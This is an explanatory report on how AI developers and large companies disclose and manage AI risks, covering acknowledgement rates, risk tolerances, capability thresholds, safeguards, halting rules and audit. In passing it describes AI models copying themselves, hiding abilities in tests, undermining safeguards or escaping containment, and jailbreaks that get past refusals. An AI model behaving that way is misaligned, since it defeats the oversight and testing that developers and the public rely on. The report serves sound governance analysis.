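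Among those developers, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment, but the sample was 13 companies, and the 15% is just Alphabet and IBM. Experts gave the two risks almost the same chance of causing severe harm or worse, so severity doesn't explain the difference. Alphabet's acknowledgement is also weak. The quoted passage, from the May 2024 version of Google's safety framework, says only that protection against systems "acting adversarially against humans may require additional Framework components".

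The 15% figure describes the corporate documents of large listed companies, and it can't be extended to everyone who builds advanced AI. Saeri and colleagues chose companies by stock market value, which excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not listed. At least one of these developers does name the risk in detail. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework tracks several dangers from autonomous systems, including models that copy themselves, hide their abilities in tests, or undermine safeguards. Saeri and colleagues also left out model cards, where a developer may discuss how a particular model misbehaves.

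### Do companies name the risks that worry experts?

The expert estimates come from a companion survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning. They estimated that, with no new measures against AI risks, 18 of the 24 each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

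Saeri and colleagues compared the experts' ranking of risks by severity with the ranking by acknowledgement. They used Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Rho was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show that companies avoid acknowledging the worst risks, but its upper limit makes a close match between the two rankings unlikely. The result was similar when experts assumed that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

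Individual risks are more informative than the correlation. Of the five risks that experts rated most severe, two (power centralization and competitive dynamics) were not acknowledged by any company in the top 100, and a third, dangerous capabilities, was acknowledged by only four. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report what affects their own finances and neglect harms to markets, institutions and the public. Weapons and cyberattacks are the only severe risk that many companies acknowledge. The passages from PepsiCo and T-Mobile fit this explanation, because a company can easily be the victim of a cyberattack.

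The severity ranking is uncertain. The estimates range only from 29% to 54%, so modest changes in opinion would reorder them. In the expert survey, Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and note that experts may have had different harms in mind when they rated the same risk. The survey covered AI welfare, but they left it out of the main comparison because the severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems and experts found the scale hard to adapt.

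Experts also rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the top 100, companies were 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each additional point of vulnerability (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 10.8). Even so, companies in sectors rated extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

This link may partly reflect how much the information sector writes about AI. Experts rated that sector extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and its companies acknowledge nearly every risk more often than other companies do, so the correlation could arise even if no company had considered its particular weaknesses. The sectors are also so broad that NVIDIA and Apple share one vulnerability rating with all of agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing.

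Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between how responsible experts considered companies for a risk and how many of those companies acknowledged it. The responsibility score combined a company's duty, ability and causal influence. General-purpose developers scored 4.9 out of 5 for misalignment and 4.6 for discrimination, yet far more of these developers acknowledged discrimination. Companies that deploy AI had their highest score, 4.7, for multi-agent risks, which 1% of them acknowledged.

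### Which risks should a given company name?

A company should only have to discuss those of the 24 risks that are relevant to how it uses AI. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital and a retailer that use the same image-recognition model. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer and could harm patients if it is less accurate on darker skin. The retailer uses it to process returned goods and could lose money to fraudsters who trick the model. A good disclosure from the hospital would name unequal performance, and one from the retailer would name security vulnerabilities.

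They propose three tiers of reporting, modelled partly on climate disclosure, where the standards vary by sector:

1. Every large company would report on a short common list of risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI.
2. Companies would add the risks to which their sector is especially vulnerable. Banks, for example, would report on fraud.
3. Companies would also add the risks for which their role in AI makes them responsible. Those that deploy AI would report on multi-agent risks.

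A large bank that deploys AI would therefore cover at least cyberattacks, fraud and multi-agent risks. Of the 21 finance companies in the top 100, 43% acknowledged the category that includes cyberattacks, 52% acknowledged fraud, and none acknowledged multi-agent risks.

The proposal still needs cutoffs, and the second tier may be hard to keep short. Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 23 risks with usable ratings, so a rule based on that label would cover most of the list for banks. Responsibility is a better basis for distinguishing between companies, at least outside model development. Experts assigned deployers primary responsibility for only two risks, environmental harm and multi-agent risks, compared with 15 for general-purpose developers.

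Saeri and colleagues argue that a company worried about helping attackers by naming its weaknesses can say a risk is relevant without describing its defenses. They add that US public companies already have to describe publicly how they manage cybersecurity risk. Companies can disclose less than this under current reporting schemes. For example, the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary scheme that began with the G7 countries, got a more structured second version in May 2026, but a company can still complete it without naming any AI risk it faces.

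### Risks a company leaves out

If a company doesn't mention a risk, it may have judged the risk irrelevant, overlooked it, or chosen not to disclose it. A stated reason for the omission helps readers tell these apart and lets them challenge the company's judgment. Stelling and colleagues check for such reasons in AI developers' safety frameworks, using a much shorter list than the 24 risks. They expect a framework to cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control, including AI that carries out AI research by itself.

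A developer that omits one of these risks can still score well if it gives a strong justification based on scientific literature, its own published threat analysis, or a review by named outside experts. It earns further credit for saying what would make it start monitoring the risk. OpenAI scored 50% on this criterion, Anthropic and G42 scored 25%, and the other nine developers scored 10% or 0%.

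OpenAI lists criteria for including a risk, such as that the harm is plausible, severe and newly made possible by AI, but it doesn't explain why the risks it left out fail to meet them. By contrast, Cohere, which scored 10%, rejects radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considers studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

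That score seems somewhat harsh, since Cohere at least tells readers which risks it excludes and why. But its reason, that research on those risks is immature, is weak. Immature research leaves a danger uncertain, and a company could use the same argument to exclude almost any new risk.

Companies that don't develop AI could also explain why they leave out certain risks. Saeri and colleagues point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which requires a company to justify in writing every control it includes or excludes. A similar statement about risks could be a short table with one line for each risk the company considers irrelevant.

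Even a complete list will go out of date, so Stelling and colleagues also check whether a developer commits to looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. One method is open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm without being told what kind of harm to look for. To get full marks, a developer would have to commit to having both its own staff and outsiders carry out such a search before release, and explain why the testers have enough time, access and expertise.

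Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on whether they look for new kinds of risk. All scored between 0% and 10%, and nine scored zero. Amazon and G42 suggest that their testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process designed to find them. A lack of methods is unlikely to explain the low scores. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and admitted that its existing categories were almost certainly incomplete. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored received a zero on this criterion.

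Developers do a little better at promising to look for new risks after release. Meta scored highest, at 63%, mainly because it commits to using what it finds to update its threat analysis. G42 and Cohere scored 25%, and the rest scored 10% or less. Looking for risks after release is useful, but the public may already have been exposed to them by then.

### Naming a risk is not managing it

A high count of named risks is weak evidence of good management, because a company could name all 24 risks and manage none of them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and cite research on environmental and social reporting in which companies disclosed strategically instead of changing what they did. They also found that companies rarely connect the measures they report to a particular risk.

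The count is still useful because the other criteria depend on the company having named its risks. A reader can't ask how a bank tests for AI fraud, or who would respond to it, if the bank has never named AI fraud as a concern.

Readers can make the test stricter by asking whether the company says that it faces or creates the risk itself. Saeri and colleagues did not require this. IBM provides examples for nine of the 24 risks, all from general guides to AI models and agents, which describe what can go wrong with the technology but not how far IBM's own products are affected. Wolters Kluwer acknowledges competitive dynamics by warning that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners". Under the stricter test, Blackstone's warning about confidential information would still count, but Wolters Kluwer's remark about other companies would not.

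## Does it define how risk is assessed?

Once a company has named a risk, readers need to know how it will find out whether the risk is acceptable. "We evaluate our models for dangerous capabilities" leaves open which capabilities, how dangerous, and when. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, described how a developer could answer these questions, and Stelling and colleagues based their scoring criteria on that process. A complete assessment of this kind has six parts:

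1. A threat scenario, which breaks the path from the model to the harm into steps.
2. A risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept, given as a probability and a severity over some period.
3. A risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is, with a threshold at which a stated response is due.
4. A test method for measuring the indicator.
5. A schedule for the tests.
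6. A reason to think that the threshold keeps the risk within the tolerance.

A tolerance concerns harm in the world, such as "at most a 1% chance per year of a billion-dollar cyberattack." People often confuse it with a threshold, which concerns how a model performs in a laboratory, such as "a score of 40% on a hacking test." A company needs the threat scenario to work out which test score corresponds to the risk it tolerates.

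### An invented assessment with numbers

Suppose a developer fears that criminals will use its model to attack a card payment processor. It could publish the following assessment, with figures invented for this example.

| Part | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A criminal group gets the model's help despite the safeguards, breaks into the payment company's network, and stops payments for days |
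| Risk tolerance | At most a 1% chance per year that such an attack causes more than $1 billion in damage |
| Risk indicator and threshold | The share of 400 simulated break-ins that the model completes; the threshold is 40% |
| Test method | Testers keep the tasks secret, give the model professional hacking tools, and use a version that doesn't refuse |
| Schedule | Each time training compute doubles, and every three months after release |
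| Reason | The calculation below |

The developer's experts estimate that 40 groups a year will try this. The safeguards stop nine in ten, which leaves four. If a group does break in, the experts put the chance of more than $1 billion in damage at one in 20. With *p* as the chance that a group with the model's help breaks in, the yearly risk is roughly:

4 × *p* × 1/20 = 0.2*p*

To keep this at or below 1%, *p* can be no higher than 5%. The experts judge that a model that can complete about half of the simulated break-ins would give a group a 5% chance. The developer sets the threshold at 40% instead of 50% because a score on 400 tasks can be off by about five points by chance, and the model could gain another five points before the next test.

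The threshold also depends on the safeguards. If they stopped only half of the groups, 20 would remain, *p* could be no higher than 1%, and the threshold would have to be much lower. According to Campos and colleagues, once a company sets any two of the tolerance, the threshold and the required strength of the safeguards, those two determine the third.

### Threat scenarios

None of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contains a calculation like this, but several contain parts of one. Their quotations and scores date from October 2025, so readers should check them against the current frameworks.

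Google DeepMind's framework refers to "uplift in reference scenarios", where uplift means the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get without it. Meta's framework describes its scenarios. In one, a model attacks a company whose software is fully patched and whose staff use multi-factor authentication. The model gets into the network, finds sensitive data, gains higher access rights, moves between machines and steals the company's intellectual property, all without human help and far more cheaply or quickly than hired criminals could. Meta also says that the ability to solve complex hacking exercises as well as a professional would make this attack possible.

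xAI set out five concrete steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry, though Meta scored higher on threat scenarios overall (41% against 31%).

No company published a probability or severity score for its scenarios. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplied likelihood by severity by observability, but neither connected these ratings to a scenario. Developers need such scores because they can't calculate where a threshold should lie from a scenario's steps alone.

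### Risk tolerance

A risk tolerance needs a probability as well as a severity. Campos and colleagues give the example of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The US Federal Aviation Administration is much stricter, accepting less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

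Google DeepMind's framework associates its capability levels with a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". xAI set a clearer threshold, which was weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism that would kill over a hundred people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Readers could tell whether an event met that threshold, but not whether xAI would accept a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of it. xAI did not specify a risk tolerance for loss of control.

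None of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance as probability times severity. Meta, OpenAI and Magic each earned 10% on that criterion because they came slightly closer than the rest. Almost every company scored zero on whether it sought outside guidance on its tolerance and on whether it justified any departure from the norms of other industries.

OpenAI has published two severity thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to explain how OpenAI meets Californian and European rules, uses a lower threshold that includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. Both are in force, and OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach,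 so readers have to check which definition a particular promise uses.

In the newer framework, OpenAI also writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". But the section on accepting risk doesn't specify what probability of harm OpenAI would accept, so outsiders still can't tell where the limit is.

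Ideally, one risk tolerance would cover all of a company's scenarios together. Campos and colleagues compare it to a budget. A developer that wants a model with stronger coding skills might allocate more of it to the risk of cyberattacks, which would leave less for other dangers.

### Risk indicators and thresholds

Thresholds in these frameworks typically use terms like "meaningful uplift", and companies rarely specify how much uplift is meaningful. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on stating thresholds in numbers.

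OpenAI did better than most because of its threshold for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it causes "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, in about four weeks.

This threshold is harder to measure than the fraction suggests. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 blog post, objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or specify how many months count as several. The post also argues that the threshold comes too late. At five times the 2024 pace, about seven months of research would produce three years' worth of progress before the threshold applied. OpenAI has a second trigger for the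 same level, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which could apply sooner, but the framework doesn't define "superhuman" in measurable terms.

The post's alternative is to halt once AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. METR, which evaluates AI models, would provide the measurements, and an independent body would decide whether a model had reached that threshold.

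Even OpenAI relies on the word "meaningful" elsewhere, defining its "High" level for biological and chemical weapons as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is better than "meaningful uplift" alone because it specifies who receives the help and what to compare it with, but it still doesn't specify how much help counts as meaningful. OpenAI repeated the wording in its May 2026 framework.

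OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further, but the High and Critical levels were still in use that November. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes tests for both levels of biological capability, but for self-improvement it includes only tests for High and no separate ones for Critical.

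METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains thresholds that outsiders could check more easily. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer and doesn't present it as an ideal. A model crosses one threshold if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and another if it more than doubles the speed at which machine learning researchers work.

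METR's example threshold for biological weapons uses a comparison rather than a score. Any model that does about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think counts as having reached the threshold, unless later evidence indicates otherwise. The developers of those three models had each taken precautions because their model might have reached a dangerous level.

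A model can also become more dangerous without changing, for instance if criminals build better tools around it. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to track indicators outside the company, such as how much criminals use language models. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for considering "model independent information" when assessing risk.

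### Test methods

A test can make a model look safer than it is if the testers don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in a test but comply when a criminal finds a way around the refusal. Campos and colleagues want testers to put in at least as much effort as a likely attacker and to aim for an upper estimate of what the model can do.

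OpenAI's May 2026 framework promises "state-of-the-art evaluations", which could mean almost any test. The company's Preparedness Framework is much more specific. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, run it at its most capable settings, and connect it to the best available supporting software. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, which would let outsiders retrain it, the testers should retrain it too. The biology tests cover five stages of creating a weapon, from the initial idea to the weapon's release, and include problems that come up in laboratory work.

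OpenAI scored 90% for this part of its framework. Five companies scored zero because they gave no sign that they match their testing to what attackers could do.

OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which test results matter. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but the chapter on measurement doesn't give their values. The final decision also rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Some of the tests can only rule a danger out because, as OpenAI explains, a model that does well on them hasn't necessarily reached the capability threshold.

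Outside experts could confirm that the tests are sound, but no company scored above 25% for involving them in designing or vetting its test methods.

### Schedules

A schedule is probably the easiest part of an assessment to make precise, because a company can set one without a theory of how AI causes harm. Anthropic earned 100% for version 2.2 of its policy, which gave both a fixed time interval and an amount of growth in training compute after which it would test again. That score doesn't carry over to the version now in force. Naver, which scored only 10% overall, earned 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

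In METR's example, the developer runs light tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) doubles. METR's November 2025 revision adds a full assessment at least every six months for the most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as when a stronger model will replace them within a month.

OpenAI ties most of its testing to deployment instead. Every model covered by the Preparedness Framework goes through the automated tests before release, and OpenAI tests earlier versions only if its forecasts suggest that they could pose a severe risk. This is a weakness because a model can be dangerous before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

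Campos and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance and the thresholds before the main training run begins. Developers can often predict from smaller models roughly how capable a larger one will be, so they have time to prepare safeguards. They would also choose the thresholds before they have a finished product and a release date to protect.

### A reason to trust the threshold

A precise threshold can still be set at the wrong level, so Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies explained why each threshold, together with the safeguards it triggers, would keep risk within the company's tolerance. Half of the companies scored 10% or less on this, and none scored above 50%.

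OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and earned 25%. Google DeepMind earned 50%, partly for its reasoning about theft. It argues that someone who stole a model able to speed up AI research could use it to build still more powerful models, so such a model needs much stronger security. This explains why security matters for such a model, but it doesn't show that the recommended level would be enough. Even METR's example has only a bracketed placeholder where the developer should justify its testing schedule.

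Campos and colleagues suggest building the justification into the test. Cybersecurity experts would first agree on which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would become the test, so a given score, unlike a score on an ordinary AI benchmark, would correspond to an estimated change in real-world risk.

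In one fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

### Are numerical thresholds premature?

Campos and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to translate test scores into numerical estimates of real-world harm. Nobody has a long enough record of AI-assisted attacks to calculate their frequency, so most of the figures would be expert guesses. Small disagreements can change the result a lot. In the invented example, changing the chance that a break-in causes more than $1 billion in damage from one in 20 to one in five raises the risk at a score of 50% to 4% per year, four times the tolerance. A published figure of 1% could make readers more confident than they should be, and a developer in a hurry might adjust its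 estimates until the model passed.

The main reply, drawing on Campos and colleagues, is that a company can't avoid choosing a level of risk, because its choice of safeguards implies one. If the invented developer had published only that its safeguards stop nine groups in ten, that statement would still be accurate after improvements in its models raised a group's chance of breaking in from 5% to 20%, and the yearly risk from 1% to 4%.

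This reply seems strong for tolerances and somewhat weaker for thresholds, because a threshold defined in words can still lead to a decision. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company believed that Astra had reached that level. The definition of Critical refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but gives no number for "many". Without a number, outsiders with the same test results couldn't have told when OpenAI would have to make that decision.

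Companies also have options between a vague phrase and a full calculation. Campos and colleagues would accept, for now, a harm described in words with a numerical limit on its probability. Companies could also use METR's comparison with three existing models, which requires no estimate of real-world risk. Or they could publish a range of estimates and explain the disagreement behind it, which would address much of the worry about false precision.

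A stated risk tolerance isn't necessarily legitimate, however. Most people who would suffer from a major cyberattack or an engineered disease have no say in how much risk an AI developer finds acceptable. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set tolerances through democratic processes, as they do in aviation. Until regulators do this for AI, Campos and colleagues ask developers to consult the public and to justify any tolerance that departs from other industries' norms.

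The case against using numbers is much weaker for most companies outside AI development, because the harms they risk usually happen often enough to count. An employer that screens job applicants with AI can compare pass rates between groups every month, and a bank can count the frauds its system missed. If such a company writes only that it "monitors for significant bias", a lack of scientific knowledge doesn't explain why it left "significant" undefined.

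## Does it define monitoring, response and responsibility?

When an assessment shows that a model has reached a dangerous threshold, the company has to respond. Outsiders can predict its response only if it has published what its safeguards must achieve, how it would detect a failing safeguard, when it would stop, and who decides.

The invented developer from the earlier example, which fears an attack on a card payment processor, assumed in its calculation that its safeguards stop nine criminal groups in ten. That share is a control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, and 90% is the threshold it has to meet. If the safeguards stopped only eight groups in ten, twice as many would get the model's help. With a 5% chance that each group breaks in, the yearly risk of a billion-dollar attack would rise from 1% to 2%, twice what the developer tolerates, even though the model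 hasn't changed.

Stelling and colleagues also scored the twelve safety frameworks on this half of the process. The table below lists twelve of their criteria, rephrased as questions, with the number of companies that scored well or badly on each.

| Question for the reader | Best score | Companies at 50% or more | Companies at 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company describe how secure a model must be at each risk threshold? | 90% | 7 | 2 |
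| Does it describe how well safeguards must prevent misuse? | 75% | 6 | 5 |
| Does it put a number on how well they must prevent misuse? | 10% | 0 | 12 |
| Does it specify its security measures in advance? | 90% | 6 | 4 |
| Does it specify its safeguards against misuse in advance? | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Does it explain how it will check that safeguards still work? | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Does it describe its response to an incident? | 75% | 4 | 5 |
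| Does it commit to halting if safeguards fall short? | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| Does it explain how it decides whether to go ahead? | 75% | 10 | 2 |
| Can people with risk expertise challenge management? | 50% | 3 | 7 |
| Do internal auditors check the process? | 50% | 1 | 9 |
| Do outside auditors check it? | 90% | 4 | 7 |

Most companies explain reasonably well how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Far fewer provide for an independent check on that decision, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

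### What the safeguards must achieve

Campos and colleagues want companies to pair each risk threshold with a control threshold that safeguards must meet if a model reaches the risk threshold. A reader can check whether the control threshold describes a result, such as "Trained attackers get past our filters in fewer than 1% of attempts." If it only describes an action, such as "We will add filters," the company could add poor filters and still keep its word.

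Three kinds of safeguard need control thresholds. Containment measures stop people from stealing a model and stop the model from escaping. Deployment measures, such as filters and user checks, limit what people can do with a model after release. Assurance processes provide evidence that a model able to cause serious harm won't do so on its own.

G42 scored highest for describing its security thresholds because its security levels specify which attackers a model must withstand. At one level, it must be "highly unlikely" that criminals, terrorists or a state could obtain the model. Google DeepMind refers to security levels published by the research organization RAND, and was the only company to score above 10% for a quantitative security threshold. OpenAI scored 10% for describing its thresholds because it didn't specify how much security would be enough.

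OpenAI gave the best description of its safeguards against misuse, setting three targets: resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), detecting harmful use, and restricting access to vetted users. Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate", and scored 10%.

No company gave a usable number for misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Such a number means little unless the company also publishes who attacked the safeguards, for how long, and what counted as success, because a filter that holds up against amateurs for an hour may fail against experts who have a month. Still, the missing number is harder to excuse than the lack of a numerical risk tolerance, because Anthropic and Meta already commit to attacking some of their own safeguards and should have figures from those tests.

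### Choosing safeguards in advance

A specialist should be able to tell from the framework, before a model reaches a threshold, which safeguards the company will put in place. Amazon comes closest on security. It lists nearly three pages of measures, including AES-256 GCM encryption and a key management service certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, a US government standard. A security engineer could judge whether those choices are sound. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which is too vague for an engineer to assess. Amazon scored 90% for specifying its measures and xAI scored zero.

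Amazon also offers some evidence that its measures work. It uses mathematical proofs to check that critical security software behaves as designed, and it rejects any update that fails a proof. This is unusually strong evidence about the software, but it can't rule out theft by an employee with legitimate access.

Most of the measures Amazon lists already apply to its current models. Stelling and colleagues wanted more detail on how these measures would change for a model that crosses a threshold. Amazon's text therefore describes its present security well, but is less useful for judging how the company would respond to a more dangerous model.

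Several other frameworks give less detail about safeguards for more dangerous models. OpenAI described its security measures for models at its High capability level but not at Critical, the level above. G42 specified its safeguards against misuse for its first three levels but not the fourth. Anthropic specified them for its lower safety level but gave only broad aims, such as "defense in depth", for the next one. This is partly understandable, because companies know least about the safeguards their most capable models will need. But it leaves outsiders with the least information about the models for which mistakes would do the most harm.

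The problem is worst for loss of control, where the methods may not exist yet. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to its most serious level of misalignment. Such a company can still publish a plan that outsiders can check. Stelling and colleagues look for whether a company states the capability level at which it will need the new methods, the technical milestones on the way, and estimated dates for reaching them. No company scored above 25% on this criterion. If a company published such a plan and then missed its milestones, outsiders would at least have an early warning.

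### Noticing that a safeguard has failed

A safeguard can work on release day and fail a month later because attackers have shared a new jailbreak or connected the model to better tools. An operational disclosure therefore includes what the company will measure after release, how often, and which results would make it act.

Campos and colleagues suggest counting the jailbroken conversations on a company's service each month. The count is useful, but it can fall either because fewer attacks succeed or because the company misses more of them. Regular test attacks avoid this problem because the testers know how many attacks they made and can calculate the share that succeeded.

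None of the companies scored above 50% for describing how it would monitor its safeguards. Anthropic's framework was among the best. For models that needed its stronger safeguards, it required staff to specify beforehand what evidence would show that risk remained acceptable, and to review performance "on a reasonable cadence". The first half of that commitment is close to operational, but "reasonable" could mean weekly or yearly. Amazon, xAI and Magic all scored zero. Amazon had described its security well, but a strong description is little evidence that anyone will check later that the security still works.

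If monitoring reveals a failure, staff need instructions they can follow quickly. A good incident plan specifies who can restrict access to a model, what they do first, and whom they inform. NVIDIA scored highest here, at 75%, because it commits to "regular safety drills" that test its emergency plans. Drills can expose problems that are hard to see on paper, such as an emergency contact who has left the company. xAI described its responses in more detail than most companies but made each step discretionary, and scored 50%. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored zero.

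### When the company would stop

Campos and colleagues expect a company that can't meet a control threshold to pause development until it can. A useful halting rule specifies what triggers the halt, which activities stop, and what has to happen before they resume. It should also cover withdrawing a model that is already on the market.

Amazon promises not to deploy a model until its safeguards are adequate, but doesn't promise to stop developing it. One version of the promise covers only models that are "publicly deployed", so Amazon might still use a dangerous model internally. Meta clearly commits to stopping development, but only of a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the rule might not apply if a competitor's model could do the same damage. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so it could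 keep the system running without breaking this commitment.

OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at its High capability level. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the Critical-level rule as a commitment to pause development. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework doesn't address withdrawing a model after release.

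The conditions for resuming are also vague. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Neither that phrase nor the framework's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk specifies how much evidence is enough. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so a newer version may have replaced these rules.

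Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI shared the top score for halting, 50%, though Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

### Who decides, and who can object

A disclosure should name the role that makes each major decision, so that readers know whom to hold accountable. Amazon specifies that a test result above its threshold goes to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

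A named decision-maker may still have a conflict of interest. The head of a model team, for example, has a product to launch and may underrate a risk that would delay it. Campos and colleagues therefore separate three jobs. A risk owner manages a particular risk and makes decisions about it. A chief risk officer runs the risk management process and challenges those decisions but doesn't make them. Auditors, who are independent of both, check whether the process works.

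Few frameworks describe a separation between making risk decisions and challenging them. Anthropic's framework had the clearest equivalent of a chief risk officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy but also approved decisions on training and deployment. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether this officer was meant to make risk decisions or challenge them. Eight companies scored zero on the criterion of having an executive risk officer.

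G42 was the only company with a dedicated risk committee at management level, and scored 90% for it. The members are G42's top lawyer, its head of technology risk and the two executives in charge of responsible AI. None of these titles suggests responsibility for sales or product launches, which is a good sign, but all four members are part of management.

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders. The group can recommend anything from approving a deployment to strengthening its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI's board provides a stronger check, because one of its committees can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision.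 No other company scored above 25% for oversight by a board committee.

Readers can judge whether a challenge could succeed by asking what happens when the challenger and the decision-maker disagree. If the decision-maker can proceed anyway, the challenger is only an adviser. It helps if the decision-maker must record the reasons for overruling an objection and send them to the board.

Employees can also raise objections, provided the people they complain about don't control the complaints process. Anthropic promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and a way to send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, while seven companies scored 10% or less.

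### What the auditors check

Internal auditors work for the company but normally report to a committee of the board, which gives them some independence from the managers they audit. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's "independent internal audit". It is unclear whether those auditors examine AI risks and safeguards or only whether staff followed procedure.

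OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA are among the seven companies that scored zero. Internal audit is common at listed companies, so some of them probably have auditors their frameworks don't mention. The score shows that they haven't committed those auditors to checking AI safety.

Outside auditors can check whether a company followed its procedures, whether its safeguards work, or whether it assessed its risks correctly. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that limit, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran every required test on time even if the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability.

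G42 promised annual external audits and scored 90%, compared with 75% for Anthropic. The difference between their commitments seems smaller than the difference between their scores. G42's audits also verify compliance with its framework, and it promises to seek outside advice on its tests and safeguards only "as deemed appropriate".

Anthropic's newer policy, version 3.4, may go further. In force since July 2026, it has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic says that in April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board, gained the power to request these reviews and approve the company's choice of reviewers. The approval power makes it harder for management to pick a lenient reviewer.

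The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that audits of this kind still have no common standard. A company can advertise an "independent audit" whether the auditor tried to break the safeguards or just read the meeting minutes. Readers should therefore check what the auditor examined, how much access they had, who chose them, and whether they can publish their conclusions.

### Which safeguard goes with which risk?

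Most large companies don't build advanced AI models and have no safety framework, but they do describe ways of reducing AI risk. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one mitigation. The researchers had planned to match each mitigation to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail, so the researchers published only the total.

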